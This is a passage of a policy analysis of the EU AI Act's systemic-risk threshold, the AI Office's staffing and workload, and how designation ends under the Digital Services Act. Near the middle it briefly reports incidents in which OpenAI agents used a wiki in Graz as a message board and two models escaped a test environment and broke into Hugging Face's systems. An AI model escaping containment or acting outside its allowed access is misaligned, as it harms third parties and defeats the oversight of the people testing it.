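A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP that matched the world's best would still meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), because that condition concerns capability. Its provider would still owe the Article 55 duties. But the Commission's guidelines tie notification mainly to the compute threshold, and unless the Commission changed them, the provider could reasonably think it had nothing to report.

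The Commission could designate such a model, but it would first have to find the model, build a case and consult the provider, and the duties would start only with the decision. It could reduce the gap by preparing designations during the three-month objection period and issuing them before the new line took effect. This would work for models already on the market, but the Commission would need an additional test based on capability for later ones.

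### Three ways to keep a threshold current

#### A fixed number that the regulator can change

The EU currently uses this system of changing the line by delegated act. Its main advantage is that a developer can work out before training whether a planned run will exceed the line. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide to change the number, and any change helps some developers and hurts others. France, for example, has an interest in a line that leaves out Mistral. A single change would also become outdated quickly. The original line was about half the compute of the largest training run at the time, while a line of 10^26 would start at a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4.

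#### A number with a compulsory review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, uses this design. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions still fit frontier models and developers. The factors it must consider include whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

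California's review is compulsory, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to make. The EU can make changes more easily but has no compulsory review. Adding one would come close to what Erben and colleagues proposed. A yearly review would probably suit the EU better than one twice a year, because the objection period alone takes three to six months.

The reviewers might also disagree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Anthropic recommended lowering thresholds from 10^26 to 10^25, the opposite of the change proposed for the EU.

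#### A threshold tied to other models

A threshold can also be tied to the frontier so that it moves without any decision. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that this kind of rule would capture a fairly steady number of new models each year. If the rule applied continuously, the presumption would have stopped covering Llama in July 2025, when Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25, above Llama's 3.8 × 10^25.

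Leading developers keep their training compute secret. If the Commission published an exact threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run, anyone could multiply it by ten to find out how much compute the leader had used. If the Commission relied on public estimates instead, a provider's duties could depend on an outsider's guess about a competitor's compute. A single enormous run, even an unsuccessful one, could also raise the threshold enough to remove many good models from the presumption overnight. Erben and colleagues suggest the overall trend in frontier training compute as a steadier basis, which would also help with the secrecy problem. No version of the rule helps if the best models no longer come from the largest runs.

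The United States briefly had a rule tied to the capability of open models. The AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 regulation, restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

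The exemption made sense for export controls, since keeping a model's weights from a foreign buyer achieves little if the buyer can download a better model for free. It is also practical, because anyone can test an open model to make the comparison. The exemption would be less suitable as a way out of the EU's systemic-risk class, because the Article 55 duties also cover accidents and loss of control in models that companies already use, and a better open model does not prevent those. A strong new Chinese open model could also end the duties of several American and European providers on the same day, whatever was happening with their own models. The approach fits the duty to protect weights much better, and the Code of Practice already uses it there.

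### Adding capability to compute

Article 51(3) also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators, which would address the two errors that would result from raising the compute line alone. A benchmark could bring in a frontier model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and it could show that Grok 3 has fallen behind. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a score, updated by the regulator every six months, that would do both.

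The effect of such a benchmark on a model's legal status is less clear. Only training compute creates a presumption under Article 51(2), so a high score would be evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities but would not reverse the burden of proof. A low score would not remove the presumption for a model above the compute threshold, though it would make the presumption easier to rebut. The delegated act would have to specify which scores require a notification.

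Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that capability tests also come too late for the first decision, because a regulator cannot test a model before it is trained. They suggest combining compute with capability evaluations to identify the most capable models, and with user numbers to identify the most widely used ones. A regulator could sensibly use compute for early notice and, once the model exists, use test results to decide whether it stays in the systemic-risk class.

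Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for better methods. If methods become six times as efficient each year, 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be worth

5 × 10^25 × 6^3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP

at the efficiency of December 2023. This would follow capability more closely than a plain count. But developers differ in how good their methods are, so a common factor of six would be wrong for many of them. Measuring it for a particular model means retraining versions without each improvement, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for outside researchers. They ask whether the authorities could fund targeted studies.

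Companies also have mixed feelings about benchmarks. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute as an imperfect indicator for now and calls for an alternative based on capabilities. But it says that relying entirely on benchmarks would offer little legal certainty, because models soon reach the maximum scores and new tests keep replacing old ones.

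### Absolute ability or distance from the leaders?

Much of the disagreement over where to set the line comes from disagreement about what makes a model dangerous. If the danger lies in what a model can do, the line should fall as developers need less compute to reach the same ability, but if it comes mainly from models that are ahead of all others, the line should rise with the frontier.

Heim and Koessler gave an early and influential defence of compute thresholds without fully choosing between these views. They argued that compute is the best first filter because it tends to increase with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Small developers also stay below the threshold because they cannot afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler proposed that models above the threshold should be examined more closely, and that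 the results should determine what their providers have to do. Precautionary duties could start at the threshold, but they thought regulators should be able to remove them if they proved unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler thought the AI Act mostly followed this approach. However, it does so only partly on the removal of duties, because it has no express way to lift them from a model that was presumed to pose systemic risk but later proves harmless. To follow their advice, the Commission would need a higher threshold or a workable way to remove those duties, preferably both.

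The best-known criticism is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also from 2024, which questions whether training compute is a good measure of risk and warns that fixed thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this overlooked that thresholds are meant only as a first filter, and that the link between compute and risk might weaken only gradually.

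Two years later, Hooker's warning about obsolescence looks right for the 10^25 threshold. DeepSeek-V3 overtook Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, so the change has not been gradual. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, acknowledged in 2025 that capability had become less correlated with pretraining compute. Ansari adds that regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to verify the compute figures companies report. The argument for using compute as a first filter has held up better, because nobody has found another measure that is available before training and works nearly as well.

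In their 2024 defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main pretraining run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1 per cent to the total. That reason no longer holds for some developers, who now spend a much larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, so the Act's broader count was the better choice.

Heim and Koessler list reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it. Better methods are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models above it pose limited risks, and the growing number of small companies that would otherwise have to comply. How well society has adapted also matters, as does the number of people who want to misuse AI and are able to. Erben and colleagues raise the underlying question of whether the threshold should give regulators early warning or cover every model at a given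 level of capability.

Early warning is the better answer under the current Act, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. If the threshold fell to 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly every general-purpose model would be presumed to have such capabilities, and its provider would have to argue for an exception. These points support raising the threshold, provided that the Commission adds a capability test for strong models below it, but they do not show that older models are safe.

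Whether a model becomes less dangerous as it falls behind the frontier depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, better models can make an old one less dangerous, because defenders can use them to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. Newer models do much less to protect people from an old model that gives useful help with a pathogen, since vaccines and public-health systems take years to improve. For such harms, the model's absolute ability matters more than how it ranks against newer models.

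A single compute threshold cannot reflect this difference. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU could not easily copy the lower threshold, because many such models are too narrow to count as general-purpose. For general-purpose models, the EU could add an indicator for dangerous biological knowledge and keep it at the same level while raising the compute threshold.

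## The AI Office and the growing number of models

If overtaken models keep their systemic-risk status and the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office will have more models to supervise every year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above the threshold more than doubles in the two years to the end of 2028, and the Office could stop supervising a model only when its provider retires it. Apart from fairness to providers, this gives the Commission a good reason to let old models leave the class, but only if supervising them takes up much of the Office's time.

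### Staff, money and outside help

The most detailed staff figures are in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) and come from a Commission official. At the end of July 2026, the AI Office had 145 people in six teams. The AI safety unit, which deals with the risks of the most advanced models, had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance unit had 34.

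Other counts differ slightly. Two days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) puts the two units' combined staff at 71. Before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The New York Times reported about 40 on 27 September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

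These figures almost certainly describe the same safety unit, and staff departures or different ways of counting could easily explain a range of 36 to just over 40. The Commission's own figures are 38 and "over 40", so 36 may be a little low. The figure of 36 also excludes the compliance unit, so AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) is wrong to describe it as the size of the EU's whole enforcement team.

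Staffing has so far grown about as fast as the number of models. The German MEP Axel Voss wrote around the start of 2025 that the Office had about 85 staff, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the Act. About 30 models were above the threshold that April. By July 2026 the two units had 72 people, and the number of models was forecast to reach 77 by the end of the year.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 people as if they were already joining. That was probably premature, since Politis also expects the new posts, about 40 across the two units, during 2027.

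The Office's funding is harder to establish. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts it at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which the United Kingdom started its AI Security Institute. The euro figure comes from a think tank, the Center for Future Generations, not the Commission. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute that year.

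The Office can draw on some outside help, but none of these advisers can decide whether a model belongs in the class. The scientific panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026 and was testing both, according to Cornelißen.

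### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Some reports give 1 September, but TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) specifies that the Commission publicly confirmed the requests on that date. In a 26 August interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers that week, which also fits the earlier date.

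Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, while Euractiv gives that number only for the questions about copyright. Both are probably right, because Mätzler describes a general request with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 providers would then have received the general request, and a smaller group would have received the safety questions as well.

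Virkkunen told Euractiv what the safety questions were about:

- how providers protect their models and infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

On copyright, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

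The Commission has not named the recipients of its formal requests or disclosed whether they included OpenAI or Anthropic. Virkkunen confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but said the Commission had left out providers with which it was already in close dialogue. Whether a company received a request is therefore poor evidence of whether it has a model in the systemic-risk class.

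Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A provider that ignores one can expect a second request, then a fine if it still does not answer. False or misleading answers can also lead to a fine. If the Office finds a problem, it can open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with EU competition law, because the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter without formally finding a breach. This approach is attractive for a small unit because it avoids a long dispute over each model.

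By autumn, safety incidents had become a large part of the work. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Its spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. Uuk writes in a later newsletter that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

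None of this work is known to concern an overtaken model. In the best-known incident, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship at the time, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times called the breach a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The most urgent problems may therefore involve models that are not yet on the market, while the systemic-risk class accumulates models that are several years old.

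### The unpublished list

Article 52(6), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, 16 months after the duty began to apply, no official list appears to be public. So there are no removals to examine, and nobody outside the Commission and the companies can tell how many models the Office supervises. The forecasts count models by estimated compute, not by confirmed legal status.

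Trade secrets may justify keeping the list short, but they hardly justify not publishing one. An entry with the model's name, its provider and the date it entered the class would reveal at most that its training compute was probably above 10^25 FLOP, which people already assume about leading models. The Commission may also be waiting for notifications of models released before August 2025, whose providers arguably have until August 2027 to notify, but it could list the newer models in the meantime.

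Because the Commission must keep the list up to date, it would have to decide what to do with overtaken models. If it listed Llama 3.1 405B in 2027 and still listed it in 2030, that would suggest that the status persists. If it removed the model without explanation, Meta could cite the removal as evidence that the Commission no longer thought the model posed systemic risk. A useful list would therefore include models that no longer have the status, with the date and reason each lost it. Companies that build on a model also need this information, because their risk checks may rely on its provider's Article 55 work.

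### New tasks from the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus did not change the rules for classifying models, but it gave the AI Office a much larger role in supervising AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how the Office and national authorities divide this work. The Office enforces the transparency rules and the bans on certain AI practices for any system whose provider also made the underlying model. It therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority normally supervises a chatbot that another company built on the same OpenAI model. The Office is also responsible for AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

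Some of these tasks are new kinds of work for the Office. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images has applied since 2 December 2026. The postponed rules for high-risk systems will presumably add more work from December 2027. Individuals and businesses can send complaints about the systems the Office supervises, and whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models have separate channels. The Office cannot plan how many complaints it will receive, and a chatbot with millions of users could draw many.

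The Office also needs procedures for this work. The Commission has drafted rules for proceedings about AI systems under Articles 75c and 75d. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (November 2026) supported most of the draft and asked for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information.

MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan for 53 additional staff to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The later proposal has only 38 new posts. The Commission might fill the other 15 by moving existing staff, or it might have reduced the plan. The new posts are at least partly for the Omnibus tasks, so they will not all help with a growing number of models.

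According to the internal document that Bertuzzi saw, the Commission also prioritised other work for 2026, namely sandboxes, the Office's supervision of AI systems and procedural rules for model providers.

### How many people per model?

To estimate the workload, one needs the size of the class under two rules. If every model above the line stays in, it has 77 models at the end of 2026 and 165 at the end of 2028, on Kumar and Manning's medians. If models stay only while they are within a factor of ten of the largest training run, the size is roughly

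models in the class ≈ new models a year × average stay in years

Kumar and Manning expect about 15 such models a year. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a model that ties the record stays in the class for about 1.53 years, while one that only just qualifies drops out almost immediately. If models are evenly distributed between these extremes, the average stay is about 0.77 years, and the class contains 15 × 0.77, or about 12, models at any time.

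The table divides the safety unit's staff by these numbers. The row with 57 people assumes that the unit gets half of the 38 proposed posts. The row with 160 uses the staffing level that eight think tanks want by 2030, according to AI Founders.

| Date and staff of the safety unit | People per model if every model stays | People per model near the frontier only |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, 38 people | 0.5 | 3.2 |
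| End of 2028, 38 people | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| End of 2028, 57 people | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| End of 2028, 160 people | 1.0 | 13 |

The unit would need about 81 people by the end of 2028 just to keep today's ratio of 0.5 people per model. That is 43 more than it had in July 2026, but the Commission has proposed only 38 new posts for both units together.

These ratios exaggerate the problem in some ways. The forecasts include models that developers never offer in the EU or have already retired. The ratios also count all models equally, although a provider usually has one safety framework and one incident process for all its models, and an old model needs much less paperwork under the Code of Practice. But the calculation assumes that everyone in the safety unit supervises individual models, which certainly overstates the staff available.

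The calculation can allow for differences in attention. Let w be the work an average model outside the frontier group causes, as a fraction of the work a frontier model causes. At the end of 2028 there would be 12 frontier models and 153 others, so the total work is proportional to

12 + 153 × w

The other models take up half of the unit's time when 153 × w equals 12, or when w is about 0.08. If a frontier model needs 100 working days of attention a year, this happens when the other models average about 8 days each. At the end of 2026, with 65 other models, they would have to average about 18 days each. As the class grows, even light supervision of the other models can therefore take up a large share of the unit's time.

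#### Which models cause the work

Eight days a year seems a lot for an unchanged model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The Office has to understand the company's safety framework anyway because of its newer models, and the company may produce no new documents about the old one unless something goes wrong.

It seems too little for a developer whose only model above the threshold was already well behind the frontier at release, because the Office then has to learn about a new company, read its framework and check its evaluations for one mediocre model. As large training runs become cheaper, there will be more developers like this, and most of the extra work will probably come from them. Removing formerly leading models from the class would do little to reduce that work.

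Llama 3.1 405B falls somewhere in between, because Meta has not signed the Code and the Office may need a lot of time to assess whatever Meta does instead.

Removing models also takes work. Suppose that the Office needed 20 working days to check the evidence and write a decision that would hold up in court. Removing the 65 models outside the frontier group one at a time would take

65 × 20 = 1,300 working days

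or about six people for a year, nearly a sixth of the safety unit. If each removal saved four days of supervision a year, the Office would need five years to recover the time. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different to make individual decisions a good way to save staff time. A higher line would remove many models with one act. A simple test against published benchmark scores could also keep the cost of each decision low.

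### Fewer models, more staff or triage

Erben and colleagues make the clearest case for giving fewer models systemic-risk status, since they want the AI Office to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. The chairs of the Code of Practice also assumed that few providers would have models with this status. Hacker and colleagues would object that a model stays just as dangerous after others overtake it.

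If an old model lost its systemic-risk status, its provider would no longer have to report serious incidents under Article 55. Losing those reports would be the main loss for the Office. It could still request information about the model, since that power covers all general-purpose models, and it could designate the model later. But the reports take almost none of the Office's time when there are no incidents, and the Office would need them if criminals started using the model. This weakens the staffing argument for ending the status of an old model whose provider remains in the class anyway.

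Voss wants more staff, and wrote that the Office needed over 200 people to implement the rules. Uuk reports that in autumn 2026 Voss said enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like. Uuk also covers the November open letter on verifying providers' claims, which came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain and has the support of the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, Russell and Yoshua Bengio also signed an appeal to the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk.

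More staff would help with verification, but a larger team would be wasted on giving every old model as much attention as a new one. None of these appeals depends on the class of systemic-risk models staying large, and people could consistently want both a stronger Office and fewer models under its supervision.

Chloé Touzet, the policy lead at the nonprofit SaferAI, argues for triage: all models would keep their status, but the Office would spend most of its time on a few. She told Soares that the Office should concentrate its resources on "the small number of providers developing the most capable models". She suggested starting with risks such as cyberattacks, without ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because there has been no visible warning. Touzet's estimate of about 35 enforcement staff matches the size of either unit alone, but her argument would be much the same with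 72 people.

The Office already does some triage. It sent its first requests mainly to companies with which it had no informal dialogue, and then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Office was expected to begin with priority issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. AI Founders predicts that a small team will mostly react to complaints. These approaches could lead the Office to different models. An old model with many users could easily attract complaints even though it poses much less danger than a new one, so the Office should not assign staff on the basis of complaints alone.

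Triage is the best short-term answer to the staffing problem because it needs no change to the Act and keeps incident reporting in place. It does little for providers, however, since a company that the Office ignores must still meet every obligation. The Commission could reduce their uncertainty by publishing what it normally expects for overtaken models, for example incident reports and a yearly confirmation that nothing material has changed. For developers whose models were never near the frontier, the Commission would do better to raise the threshold, which would save considerable time and deprive the Office of little useful information.

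## Large online platforms under the Digital Services Act

Some other EU laws that place stricter duties on certain companies also specify how those duties end. The rule is particularly simple in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The Commission designates a service for stricter duties based on its number of users, and must end the designation once that number has stayed below the threshold for a year.

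### Entry and exit by the same number

Article 33 of the DSA applies to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. People who only view others' posts count as users. Providers must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission and national authorities can ask how they calculated them.

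A service enters the class only when the Commission designates it by decision, after hearing the provider. Designation took two months for Amazon's store in 2023, but it can take much longer. WhatsApp reported 46.8 million users of its public channels in February 2025, according to Brussels Signal (2025), and the Commission did not designate it until January 2026. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its decision. They include assessing and reducing systemic risks, paying for an independent audit, giving researchers access to data and paying the Commission a supervisory fee.

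Under Article 33(5), reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the Commission "shall terminate the designation" if the service stays below the threshold for "an uninterrupted period of one year". It cannot keep the designation even if the service still seems dangerous. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission "may" reassess a designated model. A provider under the DSA does not have to request termination, but the Commission has no deadline for its decision. The extra duties end four months after the Commission notifies the provider of the decision, so a slow decision prolongs them.

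The threshold can also change. If the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level, the Commission must adjust the number by delegated act to keep it at a tenth of the population. The population was about 447 million in 2020, so a 5 per cent rise would lead to a threshold of

447 million × 1.05 × 0.10 ≈ 47 million users

The EU's population had grown by only 2.7 million, or 0.6 per cent, by October 2025, according to the European Commission's *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The report concluded that the threshold of 45 million users was still adequate. The Commission must evaluate the DSA again by 17 November 2027.

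Both laws let the Commission update a threshold by delegated act, but only the DSA specifies when it must do so and how to calculate the new number. Legislators could easily set these rules because population changes slowly. The largest AI training run has historically grown by a larger percentage in a week than the EU's population did in those five years.

### Stripchat, the only exit so far

Stripchat, an adult video platform run by the Cypriot company Technius, is the only service to have left the DSA's strictest class.

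| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2023 | The Commission designates Stripchat |
| 29 February 2024 | Technius asks the General Court to annul the designation |
| August 2024 | Stripchat reports about 27 million monthly EU users |
| June to November 2024 | The reported average falls to just under 20 million |
| 27 May 2025 | The Commission ends the designation and opens an investigation into Stripchat |
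| Late September 2025 | The extra duties end |
| 26 November 2025 | The Commission sets a supervisory fee for Stripchat |
| 26 March 2026 | The Commission preliminarily finds that Stripchat broke the DSA |
| 14 October 2026 | The General Court upholds the 2023 designation |

The user figures come from heise online's *Digital Services Act*, which reports the platforms' own disclosures. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content* (2025), the Commission ended Stripchat's designation because Stripchat had asked it to and the Commission had found that the site's average user count was below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The press release does not state when that year began or what the average was, and the Commission's public list of designated services gives only "below 45" million.

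Stripchat still has the DSA's general duties, including ensuring a high level of protection for minors, but the Cyprus Radiotelevision Authority now supervises its compliance. The provider of an AI model that lost its systemic-risk status would also keep some duties, but the AI Office would continue to supervise its compliance.

The Commission could still pursue Stripchat for its conduct before the exit. The investigation it opened on the same day continued, and its preliminary findings in March 2026 covered Stripchat and three sites still in the class. SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission also set the supervisory fee two months after the extra duties ended. Technius is challenging that fee in a separate case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius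 filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*.

Technius continued its case against the original designation. At the hearing, it argued that new user data showed Stripchat should never have been in the class (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The General Court accepted that the company still had an interest in a ruling (headnotes in InfoEUROPA, 2026, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*), but upheld the designation (Baldari, 2026, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*). By then, Stripchat had been out of the class for nearly 17 months, so the exit rule had helped it much sooner than a court victory could have.

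By November 2025 the European Commission had made 25 designations and ended one. It has since designated WhatsApp, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. Its list of 6 November 2026 shows no other designation that has ended, and none is publicly known as of early December.

#### When the count is in dispute

Pornhub has also reported about 27 million users, but it remains designated because the Commission has determined that the true number is above 45 million. A provider therefore cannot end its designation just by publishing a low figure.

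XVideos reported 150 million users in 2023, 84 million in August 2024 and 31 million in February 2025. Its operator attributed the latest drop to a better method of counting visitors in incognito mode, each of whom had previously been counted as several people. The new figure may well be more accurate, but most of the drop apparently came from the change in method, not from users leaving. The Commission still lists XVideos at 160 million users.

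### Providers that consider their services safe

The DSA has no procedure for a provider to show that its large service poses little risk. The provider can dispute the user count or whether the service is an online platform, but once the Commission has established both, the service is classed as a very large online platform.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged this system. It told Reuters that its "highly curated business model" did not present a systemic risk (Foo, *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle over online content rules*). Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the part of the business that hosts other sellers counts as an online platform. The company estimated that this part had about 30 million users, based on other sellers' share of sales. But it could not tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen other sellers' offers,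 so the Commission counted them all.

The General Court accepted this in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). The court also rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. The judges reasoned that a marketplace of that size can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, according to eucrim.

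In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (EU General Court, 19 November 2025), Amazon accepted its user count but challenged the threshold itself. It argued that legislators should have used qualitative criteria or a presumption that providers could rebut. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the law, but thought that examining each service would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. The court agreed that Amazon's alternatives would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needed for enforcement. It also held that legislators have broad discretion in this field, so a court can reject their choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate".

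Amazon also claimed that large marketplaces are safer than small ones because they protect their reputations. The EU General Court (2025) replied that effective checks "until now" do not rule out future harm while the service has at least 45 million users.

Technius made a similar argument about Stripchat. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, which intervened in the case, replied that the Commission does not have to find a risk before it designates a service, because assessing risks is one of the duties that follow designation (ARTICLE 19, *EU Court of Justice*).

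#### What the judgments mean for AI models

These rulings would make the 10^25 FLOP threshold hard to overturn in court. Judges would probably accept that legislators may use a rough number to decide which models need closer supervision. A provider would also gain little by pointing to a good safety record, and the AI Act guidelines already exclude arguments based on mitigations.

The equal-treatment argument for overtaken models also looks somewhat weaker after the Amazon judgment. Where legislators have broad discretion, different treatment is unlawful only if it is "arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate" for the law's aim. A provider that wants a court to declare part of the AI Act invalid would have to meet this demanding test, but it could instead ask the court to interpret the Act as allowing a later review.

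The judgments do not support permanently keeping a model that has fallen behind the frontier in the systemic-risk class. The DSA makes the number of users the legal condition, while the AI Act treats compute only as evidence of capability. The court's reply to Amazon also depends on the platform's current size, because a platform can expose millions of people to illegal products only while it has millions of users. A model's compute total, by contrast, never falls.

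### An equivalent test for models

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, when the service had 159 million monthly users in the EU. If more than 70 per cent of them left and stayed away for a year, the Commission would have to end the designation. The AI models behind ChatGPT would still be above the AI Act's compute threshold after the same loss of users.

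The main condition in the AI Act concerns a model's capability, not its reach, so counting users instead would not solve this problem. The equivalent test would have to compare a model with the best models at the time.

One option is to tie the threshold to the frontier by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, though it would still measure compute rather than capability. Based on the usual estimate of Grok 4's training compute, Llama 3.1 405B would have dropped below this threshold in July 2025. With the DSA's one-year wait and four-month delay, Meta's extra duties would have ended in November 2026.

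A capability gap would be closer to the legal condition:

gap at time t = (best score at t) − (the model's score)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model could leave the systemic-risk class after trailing the leader on Epoch AI's index by at least 20 points for a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the best score has since risen by about 1.6 points a month. At that rate, GPT-5 would be 20 points behind after 12.5 months, in late August 2026. It would leave the class in late August 2027, and its duties would end in late December 2027.

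The regulator would need to control how providers measure the gap. A provider that wanted an old model to leave the class would have a reason to test it badly, just as a platform may prefer a counting method that gives a low user count. The Commission can run its own tests, and it could require providers to use a fixed set of benchmarks and publish the results. The Zalando judgment also suggests that a model should stay in the class if its provider cannot show which side of the limit it is on. For example, a model might leave the class only if the upper end of its score range is at least 20 points below the leader.

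### Why the DSA makes services wait

Without a waiting period, a platform near 45 million users could enter and leave the class repeatedly. This is a practical concern because, on the Commission's list, XNXX has 45 million users, LinkedIn has 45.2 million logged-in users and Roblox has 46.6 million. The table shows a hypothetical platform that the Commission has already designated. It treats two consecutive six-month averages as a year and ignores the time the Commission takes to decide.

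| Period | Average monthly users | If status followed every count | Under Article 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 46 million | In the class | In the class |
| Second half of 2027 | 44 million | Out | In the class |
| First half of 2028 | 46 million | In the class | In the class |
| Second half of 2028 | 44 million | Out | In the class |
| First half of 2029 | 43 million | Out | The Commission must end the designation |

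The status would change three times if it followed every count, but changes only once under Article 33. Each unnecessary change would move supervision between the Commission and a national authority. The platform might also dismiss its auditors and have to rehire them six months later. The rule avoids this by making exit harder than entry. A single average of 45 million is enough for designation, but a service loses the status only after a whole year below that number.

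The disadvantage is that a platform that suddenly loses its users keeps the extra duties for at least 16 months. That may be acceptable for a marketplace, but it is a long time for an AI model. At the recent pace, the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 26 points in 16 months, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the example above, GPT-5 would be about 46 points behind the leader when its duties ended, as far behind as Llama 3.1 405B is now.

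Models probably need a shorter wait than platforms, which can win back users. A model is much less likely to return to the class because, unless modified, it cannot catch up with a record that only rises. Its measured position could still improve if the regulator changed the benchmarks or better tools brought out more of its abilities. To guard against this, the Commission could require two consecutive results below the limit, six months apart, and restart the count whenever the provider substantially improved the model.

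## Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

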